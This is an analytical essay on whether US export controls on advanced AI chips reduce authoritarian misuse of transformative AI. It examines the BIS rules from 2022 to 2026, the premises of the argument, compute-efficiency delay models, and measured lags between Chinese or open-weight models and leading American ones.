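# Does restricting rivals' access to advanced computing reduce authoritarian misuse of transformative AI?

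## What is being restricted, and by whom

Export controls are legal limits on what firms may sell or transfer abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, out of China and some other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules and decides license applications. Most of its stated reasons are military, but one concerns repression. The bureau argues that a government without effective democratic checks can use AI to watch and control its people, and that AI depends on hardware Washington can withhold. Supporters of the controls apply the same reasoning to future AI far more powerful than today's. Whether withholding the hardware would reduce such misuse is disputed, and the answer depends on how the chips work, who makes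 them and what the rules cover.

### The chips and the firms behind them

An AI chip is a processor that performs an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the work of running a large AI model. These chips are commonly called GPUs because they developed from graphics processing units. The best-known are the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell series, all sold by Nvidia, a US company. People in the field call the computing power these chips supply "compute."

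Developers need compute for training and inference. Training builds a model once, by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that hold what it has learned) using a huge body of text. Inference is running the trained model, which takes compute each time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. Inference takes about 2 × N operations for each token the model processes or generates.

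Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. One H100, at a realistic 400 trillion operations a second, would need about 475 years to do this; 10,000 of them would need about 17 days. If a hundred million people then each put 10,000 tokens a day through the finished model, their use would consume as much compute every thirty days as the training did. *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer take even more compute to run. A government that obtains a copy of a strong model therefore still needs many chips to run it across a police force or an army.

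Very few firms can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips but relies mainly on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the most advanced chips in the world, to manufacture them. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. Each AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory.

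Most of these firms are outside the United States, so Washington uses the foreign direct product rule to reach them. Under this rule, an item made entirely overseas, with no American parts, can still fall under US law if its maker relied on US technology, design software or equipment, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. Practically every advanced chip is made with at least one of these. Even so, the United States depends on the Dutch and Japanese governments to restrain their own toolmakers, which stand to lose sales. ASML made 29% of its 2023 sales in China, according to ICLE.

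The rules cover both finished chips and the machines that make them. A ban on chip sales immediately limits the compute that a rival can buy. A ban on machines limits the chips that the rival can make for itself, which takes longer to have an effect but may last longer, because a factory without the right tools stays behind until someone else can build them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) links the two controls by describing domestic production as another way for China to get the chips that it may not buy.

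The two controls can also work against each other, because Chinese firms that cannot buy from Nvidia have more reason to pay for a domestic substitute. For this reason, Ben Thompson, a technology analyst whom ICLE cites at length, would tighten the controls on machines and drop those on chips. Supporters of the chip controls answer that powerful AI may arrive before any substitute does.

### Transformative AI and authoritarian misuse

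That answer depends on what "powerful" means, and writers define it differently. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its effects, as AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has argued for strict chip controls, focuses on ability instead. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, he described AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, and expected it most likely in 2026 or 2027.

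A developer could meet Amodei's test inside one laboratory on a given day, but Karnofsky's requires the technology to spread through an economy, which takes years of building and a great deal of inference. The choice of test affects the case for controls. Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst quoted by ICLE, says that training a model does almost nothing by itself, and that growth and military strength come from running it on a large scale. If he is right, a state could have a model that passes Amodei's test but lack the chips to benefit much from it.

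"Authoritarian misuse" here means the use of AI, by a government without effective democratic checks, in any of four ways:

- repression at home, such as automated surveillance and censorship of the government's own population;
- repression exported, where the government supplies other regimes with the tools or the training to do the same;
- coercion of other states, through weapons, cyberattacks or the threat of them;
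- lock-in, a political order that AI makes so durable that neither its own people nor outsiders can remove it.

The evidence is stronger for some of these kinds of misuse than for others. Governments already use AI for surveillance at home and sell the tools for it abroad, while lock-in is a forecast. These misuses may also need very different amounts of compute, so a limit on chips that hampers one could leave another unaffected.

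### The rules since October 2022

The United States blacklisted several Chinese surveillance companies in 2019. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first general restriction on AI chips, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It required a license to send China any chip above a set performance level, or any computer containing one. Officials were to review most applications under a "presumption of denial," meaning they would refuse by default. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a license before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips.

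In explaining the restrictions, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence, and to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. Officials also stated that China was using advanced AI tools "without regard for basic human rights to monitor, track, and surveil citizens." In the rule, the Bureau lists human rights abuses among the concerns behind the restrictions as a whole and cites them again to justify the controls on machines. Its standard for judging licenses counts the observance of human rights throughout the world among US foreign policy interests. This concern has a statutory basis, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lists the protection of human rights and the promotion of democracy among the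 purposes of export control.

So repression was an official ground for the policy from the start, but a lesser one. The background to the rule describes the weapons programs in paragraphs of detail and the surveillance in a sentence or two. The reasons it gives for the Bureau's earlier blacklisting of particular Chinese organizations are nuclear work, military supercomputing and military modernization. Of the four forms of misuse, it covers repression at home and, through the military material, coercion of other states. The surveillance it describes was already happening in 2022, with the AI of that time. The claim that chip controls would prevent a future government from entrenching itself with transformative AI goes well beyond this and needs its own evidence.

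Nvidia responded to the 2022 limits with versions of its chips that fell just inside them, such as the H800, which had a slower connection between chips. (ICLE's brief mistakenly counts the H200 among these reduced models; it is a full-strength product that Nvidia sells in the United States.) In October 2023 the Bureau closed this gap by replacing the connection-speed test with one based on "performance density," roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. It also extended the license requirement for chips to 43 countries, so that buyers could not route chips to China through a neighbor, and added more types of chipmaking machine to the controls.

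On December 2, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory and more machines to its list of restricted items, and claimed authority over more equipment made abroad. It said that advanced AI needs this memory, and that the resulting systems could support cyberattacks, help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction and assist mass surveillance.

The most ambitious rule never took effect in practice. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes 18 allies as exempt from the restrictions, about 120 countries as subject to a cap, and adversaries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as shut out. The rule would also have controlled the export of certain models' parameters.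 Companies were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to disregard the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

The administration then loosened the older rules as well. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% payment to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the terms on January 15, 2026. Officials now judge each application to export the H200, the closest competing chip from the US firm AMD, or weaker chips on its merits instead of presuming refusal. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing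 performance", a score that combines its speed with the precision of its arithmetic, below 21,000. Nvidia's B200, from the Blackwell series, exceeds both limits.

Total shipments of a given chip, such as Nvidia's H200, to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must also certify that exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. An independent US laboratory must test samples before shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, including those who would rent the chips remotely.

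On January 14, 2026, Trump imposed the 25% charge through a separate legal measure, a tariff on certain advanced chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there (White & Case, *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*). The Bureau's new policy applies only to exports from the United States, and shipments to China from any other country still face the presumption of denial. An H200 made in Taiwan would therefore have to enter the United States and incur the tariff before going to a Chinese buyer.

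The official reasoning had changed too. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote about what China would do with the chips. In the background to the January 2026 rule, it wrote about American technological superiority and leadership in AI, and did not mention surveillance or human rights. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, said in its announcement that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." If denying compute to China prevents repression, allowing these sales gave up some of that protection for commercial and strategic gains.

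Policy tightened again on November 19, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The rule restricts overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass them on. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. The text uses "Super Intelligence" throughout where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence," because a presidential order replaced the term. The Bureau's examples of dangers include better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, which have more to do with coercing other states than with repression at home.

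The rules are strictest for companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For other countries, the restrictions track the risk of diversion and relations with Washington more closely than whether a government is authoritarian or democratic. Brazil and Indonesia hold competitive elections, but chips bound for either now need a license unless the buyer is American. Buyers in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, also need licenses in most cases, but officials review their applications under a presumption of approval, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and some approved buyers need none. The Emirates therefore receive more lenient treatment than Brazil, which would be unlikely if the policy were designed only to keep advanced AI from unelected governments.

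## The argument and its premises

Researchers and AI companies, not the Bureau of Industry and Security, have made the fullest case for using chip controls against authoritarian misuse. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020), a Brookings Institution paper, made an early version of the case that did not depend on any forecast about transformative AI. It proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips. Companies in those countries held over 90% of the world market for these machines. Khan and Flynn estimated that the ban would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, weighted by quality, from 3% to 0.2%. China would then have to import its advanced chips, and the governments of the exporting countries could decide who got them.

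They recommended that democracies keep selling China the chips themselves for peaceful commercial use, partly so that Chinese buyers would not turn to domestic factories, but refuse to supply its army and surveillance agencies. They wrote that this could go far toward "largely preempting" China's development and use of many dangerous technologies.

Their plan works only if sellers can tell harmless buyers from harmful ones and the chips stay with the buyer. The October 2022 rules were much broader and applied to every buyer in China. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, gave a Senate subcommittee a reason to distrust selective sales when he said that China channels commercial AI into military and intelligence work under a doctrine of "military-civil fusion." He also explained that supporters concentrate on hardware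 because China already has skilled researchers and plenty of electricity. He considers chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor in China's progress that Washington can control.

### Amodei's two worlds

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model called R1 that came close to the best American models on some tasks, apparently at much lower cost. Many observers concluded that the chip controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more.

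Amodei first observed that models improve steadily as developers spend more on training. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of ability. He guessed that this cost falls about fourfold a year. But developers put the savings into stronger models, so their total spending keeps rising. He therefore saw a cheap model from DeepSeek as roughly in line with this trend. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would still take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

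Amodei thought that several American companies would have millions of chips, and that export controls would determine whether China did too. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and had probably obtained some of them through smugglers. Amodei accepted that smuggling on this scale can be hidden, but doubted that anyone could hide $10 billion or $100 billion of it, so controls that let tens of thousands of chips through could still stop millions.

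If China gets millions of chips, Amodei expects a "bipolar" world in which both countries have extremely capable AI. China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China does not get them, the world would be "unipolar," at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such AI. Because AI can help build better AI, they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

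Amodei says in a footnote that the restrictions are meant to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the benefits of AI in science and medicine. He adds only at the end of the essay that China's government has violated human rights and would be "far more unfettered" if it matched the United States in AI.

Preventing military dominance is a narrower aim than preventing repression, and probably an easier one. Military dominance depends on how a state's AI compares with that of other states, whereas repression depends on how it compares with its citizens' ability to resist. AI that is two years out of date may be enough to repress them.

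In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, Amodei said he thought the United States should aim for its best models to be two years ahead of China's, and that a longer lead "isn't feasible." It might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe. He expected Chinese chipmakers to catch up within 10 to 15 years, but considered this almost irrelevant because the critical period would come by 2030 at the latest. Meanwhile, the United States could negotiate international rules from a position of strength and let Chinese customers use American models over the internet for work such as drug development, while blocking requests about weapons.

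### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gives more weight to repression. It argues that authoritarian rule has always had a limit, because rulers need people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that sufficiently powerful AI could do this work instead. It then describes two scenarios for the competition with China in 2028.

In the better scenario, the United States has tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking machines and acted against smuggling. It has also restricted remote access to chips in foreign data centers. It has restricted distillation too, in which Chinese companies cheaply copy a stronger model's abilities by training their own model on its outputs. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

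In the worse scenario, the US government has left these routes open or loosened the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China deploys them faster than the United States does, its hackers get into more foreign infrastructure, and its companies sell cheap AI services and data centers to much of the developing world.

Anthropic's introduction to the paper warns of "automated repression at scale" in the worse scenario. But the full description of that scenario covers economic and military use, hacking and foreign sales, without explaining how repression inside China would differ between the two scenarios. This omission is serious because even with a lag of 12 to 24 months, China's government would have models in 2028 as good as the American ones of 2026 or 2027. By Anthropic's account, the government was already using AI for repression in Xinjiang on a scale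 that human officers could not have managed alone. Anthropic does not estimate how much repression the lag would avert.

Anthropic's view of what a lead is worth has also shifted. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company told the Department of Commerce that the first nation to build powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain "a decisive strategic advantage." A year later it rejected the image of a race with a finish line and described a continuing contest. In such a contest, the United States has to keep its lead for as long as the danger lasts, whereas a short lead at the right moment would be enough if there were a finish line.

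In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries. He suggested that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But three years is longer than either the lead he had called feasible or the best outcome in Anthropic's scenarios, so by his own estimates the comparison exaggerates what the controls could achieve. The essay also argues that democracies should lead because AI might make repression permanent.

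Supporters outside the AI companies make a similar case. Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, warned the Senate's banking committee of "personalized state power" in his testimony, *AI and the American Dream*. A government with this power uses AI to combine a person's location, purchases, medical records and social contacts, and then tracks or coerces that person individually. Feith fears that Beijing will build such systems without legal restraints and export them.

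### Who gains from the controls

Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain commercially if they have fewer chips. The other policies it recommends, such as punishing distillation and promoting American AI abroad, would also help its business. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, notes that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. Before joining Anthropic, Chhabra coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, according to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, and the Biden administration wrote the 2022 controls. However, Anthropic gives up some revenue for its position by refusing to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

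Nvidia sells the chips and has the opposite interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump in 2025 to lift a ban on selling China the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. He argued that America is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none of them (Phenomenal World, 2025). Khan and Flynn also wanted China to depend on foreign chips, but they wanted to deny it the machines to make its own. Feith disagrees with Huang, arguing that more sales would help Chinese companies train better models and export their own AI systems, and that Beijing would pursue self-sufficiency in chips whatever Washington did.

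These interests are a reason to check each side's figures, but they do not make either side wrong. Khan and Flynn made the core argument before Anthropic existed.

### Six premises

For the controls to reduce authoritarian misuse of transformative AI, six things have to be true:

1. With less compute, a rival state has weaker AI or can run less of it.
2. The controls reduce the compute that the rival can use, even after smuggling, remote access and its own chip production.
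3. The shortage coincides with the arrival of transformative AI.
4. The rival's government would misuse that AI, and the misuse needs the compute it is missing.
5. The countries that gain the lead use it in such a way that total misuse falls, counting any misuse of their own.
6. The side effects, such as a more dangerous race or a greater risk of war, do not outweigh the gain.

The first premise covers two effects, one on how capable a rival's models are and one on how much the rival can use them. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that followed Amodei's 2025 essay, one participant objected that China could steal the first extremely capable models. Another replied that China probably still would not have enough compute for inference to compete. If the reply is right, theft would give China equally capable models, but it could not run them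 on the same scale.

Supporters have argued least for the fifth premise. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a brief from a Georgetown University research center, claims that democracies can ensure safe and ethical use of advanced chips by controlling their production. This assumes democratic governments would use their control well. Amodei is more cautious. He worries that a government, including a democratic one, could use an army of autonomous drones to entrench itself in power, and he would require members of his coalition to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression.

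### Reducing, delaying and preventing

Controls prevent a misuse if they stop it from ever happening, and delay it if they make it happen later. They reduce misuse if they lower the total amount, whether because it starts later, reaches fewer people or is less thorough. A delay is therefore a kind of reduction, but it can be small. Suppose automated repression would begin in 2028 without controls and in 2030 with them. By 2038, people would have lived under it for eight years instead of ten, a reduction of 20%. By 2078, they would have lived under it for 48 years instead of 50, a reduction of 4%.

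Khan and Flynn come close to claiming prevention when they write "largely preempting." In Anthropic's better scenario, the delay is one or two years for each new advance. Amodei hopes that such a delay could lead to something more lasting, either because the lead reinforces itself or because the United States uses it to negotiate international rules. A change of government in the rival state or new defenses against surveillance could have the same result. But the controls cannot cause any of these on their own.

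A shortage of chips for inference might last longer than a lag in model quality. Chinese developers could match an American model after two years and still lack the hardware to run it on the messages of more than a billion people. The controls would then reduce repression for as long as the shortage lasted, provided this kind of repression needs that much compute.

The four forms of misuse depend on the premises in different ways.

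| Form of misuse | What the controls would have to do | What this depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Repression at home | Keep the government's AI too weak or too scarce to control its own people | Whether repression needs more compute than the government would have anyway |
| Repression exported | Leave the state too few chips, or too poor a product, to supply other regimes | Whether the shortage reaches exports, and whether companies elsewhere sell the same tools |
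| Coercion of other states | Keep the state's AI behind that of the countries it might threaten | Whether the lead is long enough, comes at the right time and does not provoke a war |
| Lock-in | Hold the state back until something removes the danger for good | Whether the leading countries use the delay well and avoid lock-in of their own |

The controls might limit exported repression sooner than repression at home. In Anthropic's worse scenario, China can sell its older chips abroad because American chips meet part of its domestic demand. Without American chips, it would have to choose between its own needs and its customers', and a government worried about its survival would presumably supply its own police first. The case is also stronger for coercion than for repression at home, since a lead of a year or two could matter a great deal between armies but very little between a government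 and its unarmed citizens.

### Why multiplying the premises misleads

If each of the six premises has an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Someone who finds every premise fairly convincing would then have to conclude that the argument as a whole probably fails.

The premises are not independent. For example, if transformative AI arrives sooner, China has less time to build its own chip industry, so the controls are more likely to still limit its access to advanced computing. The chance that all six premises are true is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of each later one, given that those before it are true. If the first has an 80% chance and each of the other five has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the result is 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 47%.

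Other connections between the premises make it less likely that all six are true. Controls that cut China's compute severely also give its government more reason to retaliate, which makes bad side effects more likely. If we know only that each premise has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

The multiplication also treats every premise as either true or false, when most are matters of degree. For example, a rival government might commit 100 units of misuse without the controls and 90 with them, because the controls halve its compute but it carries on with the chips it has left. If the leading countries' own misuse adds 2 units and the side effects do harm equal to another 3, the controls still achieve a net reduction of 5. If those figures are 6 and 7 instead, the controls leave the world 3 units worse off. The 74% left over from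 the first calculation therefore includes modest successes as well as outcomes worse than having no controls.

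## Whether less compute means weaker AI

A state short of compute can almost certainly run fewer copies of its models. It is harder to judge whether the models themselves will be weaker, because Chinese companies with a fraction of their American rivals' compute have built models that are only months behind the best American ones.

### How compute limits a developer

Developers need compute for training, inference and experiments. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times as much text takes a hundred times the compute. A developer with few chips can train for longer, but if training takes a year, the finished model will be based on year-old ideas.

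Most of the compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Researchers train many small models to see which designs and data work, then larger ones to check that an improvement survives at scale. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. A company with a tenth of a rival's compute can test fewer ideas, or must test them on models too small to give reliable answers.

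Epoch AI has documented such deficits. It found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent even more.

A government can ease the limit on training by pooling chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for one company to match an American training run. CSIS thought that China could probably already match the largest American clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips each, but that pooling would fail by 2030, when a single leading model might need millions. While pooled chips are training one company's model, nobody else can use them for experiments or to serve customers.

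### How efficiency turns a deficit into a delay

Amodei's argument relied on gains in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year. In 2020, a team that included him estimated that efficiency improved by a factor of about 1.68 a year, much slower than the fourfold rate he guessed in 2025.

Because of this trend, a shortage of compute acts as a delay. Suppose a rival has 1/D of the leader's compute and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. The rival can build a model as good as the leader's present one after t years, when gᵗ = D, so:

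t = ln D / ln g

A tenfold compute deficit means a delay of about 2.1 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, 1.7 years at Amodei's fourfold rate and 1.3 years at sixfold. A hundredfold deficit doubles each delay.

The formula assumes that new methods reach the rival at once. If the leader keeps them secret for six months, the delay grows by six months. Secrecy has increased since 2019, when OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2. In 2023, the company disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4.

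The formula also holds the rival's compute fixed. If the rival doubles its compute every year, a tenfold deficit delays it by only 1.3 years at the threefold rate and 0.9 at the sixfold rate. Controls that stop a rival's supply from growing therefore delay the rival much longer than controls that only keep its supply at a tenth of the leader's. If the leader keeps buying chips while the rival cannot, D rises every year and the delay lengthens.

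### Wider access and a higher frontier

Rising compute efficiency helps the leading developer as well as its rivals. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects. Through the "access effect", a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Through the "performance effect", a given budget buys more performance, so the developer with the largest budget can reach levels that nobody has reached before.

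In their example, no one can at first train a model with some dangerous ability. As training becomes more efficient, the largest investor can do it first, then a mid-sized company, and finally an individual. By then the largest investor has developed abilities that the others lack. For states, this means that a shortage of compute delays a given ability but seldom rules it out, while the state with more compute stays ahead.

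In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic reports that developers of the Firefox web browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, could turn newly published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic's lead gave defenders some months to repair their software before a similar kind of skill became available to everyone.

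The value of the leader's advantage depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues note that some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model adds little. Computers could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and face recognition has reached error rates of about one in a thousand on some tests. A fairly weak language model may already catch most of the phrases a content filter is meant to block. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, everyone else catches up. In direct contests, by contrast, a small advantage can decide the outcome. Face recognition and content filtering are standard tools of surveillance and censorship, so a lag in model quality may do little to hinder those forms of repression. It could still hinder cyberattacks on a well-defended state.

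### The measured gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To measure China's lag, it takes the best Chinese model on a given day and works out how long ago the best American model had about the same score. It makes a similar comparison between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this for hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

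| Measured by | Period or date | Models compared | Subject of the tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American | General ability (ECI) | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | General ability (ECI) | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
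| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The open-weight comparisons are a reasonable stand-in for China, since nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. They are becoming less reliable, though, because Alibaba, a large Chinese technology company, keeps its best models closed. China's best models may therefore be more capable than the best open-weight model.

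The four-month figure relies on a lenient test that favors open models. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of simulated reruns of the scoring. When the open model had to have a higher actual score, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in points between open and closed models was about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released more than eight months apart.

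Public benchmarks probably also overstate the followers' performance, because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also cautions that private tests may overstate the gap, because outside companies often host the open models during these tests and poor hosting may lower their scores. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, criticizes the standard comparisons for running every model in a simple setup instead of in the software it was trained to use.

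A lag behind past models is also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) used a different index and found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which scored 51, matched an OpenAI model only 3.4 months older. But Anthropic's newest model had already scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to reach that score.

It is not clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate of the lag on cyber tasks has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate for open models has grown slightly, from three months to four. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01,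 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, thinks the benchmark results of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, make the American lead less clear than before. Most of these results fit a lag of four to eight months.

### Why the gap is shorter than the deficit suggests

The formula can also be used to estimate a rival's compute deficit from its lag. A seven-month lag implies a deficit of only about twofold if efficiency improves threefold a year, or threefold if it improves sixfold. Even if the rival also doubles its compute every year, the implied deficit is no more than about fourfold. Something must account for the difference between a fourfold deficit and a tenfold one.

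The true deficit may be less than tenfold, because Epoch AI's comparison is between one of the richest American companies and two of the smaller Chinese ones. CSIS projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China about 4.6 million, a threefold difference, though the American chips are better on average. Smuggled and rented chips would reduce the deficit further.

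Published methods help too. After OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other companies produced similar models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and with little public information. But Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold deficit in compute. A follower that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader can copy the follower's methods too.

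Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, favors the follower more clearly, because the weaker developer has more to learn from the stronger model. DeepSeek's R1 can be distilled with about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on a large scale. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens.

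Epoch AI studied the distillation of R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Distillation reduced the compute needed by a factor of a hundred or more on a mathematics test, but only by a factor of several on difficult science questions. The difference suggests that the technique works best for narrow skills, and distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts. They also still need trial-and-error training to reason well, which takes compute. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it.

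That would be enough to explain the measurements. If distillation is equivalent to having four times the compute, a tenfold deficit becomes 2.5-fold, and at Amodei's rate of progress the delay is about eight months. Without distillation, the delay would be about 20 months, within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for in its better scenario. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible, but it holds only if the deficit is real and American companies keep Chinese developers from using their models. Anthropic adds that tighter chip controls would also hinder distillation, since a developer needs a minimum of compute to do it well. Companies can also withhold their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, though they lose sales by doing so.

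Individual models fit the theory less well. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 after training with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many. General progress that cut the compute needed fourfold each year would explain only a twofold saving over that time. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about ninety times as many as Kimi K2.5. The estimates for the American models are speculative, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. Even so, compute limits what a developer can achieve, and some developers get much closer to that limit than others.

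### DeepSeek's R1 and what followed

Both sides cite R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, compared with a very rough estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. Critics of the controls conclude that a Chinese company could reproduce a leading American model within months using a tenth of the compute.

Amodei replied that DeepSeek's V3, the model on which R1 was built, was at best on trend for falling costs. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train V3, while Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions on the somewhat older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He reasoned that if costs fall fourfold a year, and V3's weaker performance accounts for another factor of two, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as an American model from a year before. He judged V3 close in performance to American models that were 7 to 10 months older.

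Amodei also guessed that the major American companies had only two to three times as many chips as DeepSeek. If progress is fourfold a year, that gap would put DeepSeek 6 to 9.5 months behind, which is consistent with the lag he observed. This agreement is weak evidence, because Amodei is an interested party and several of the numbers are his guesses. But if DeepSeek was never far behind in compute, R1 does not show that compute hardly matters.

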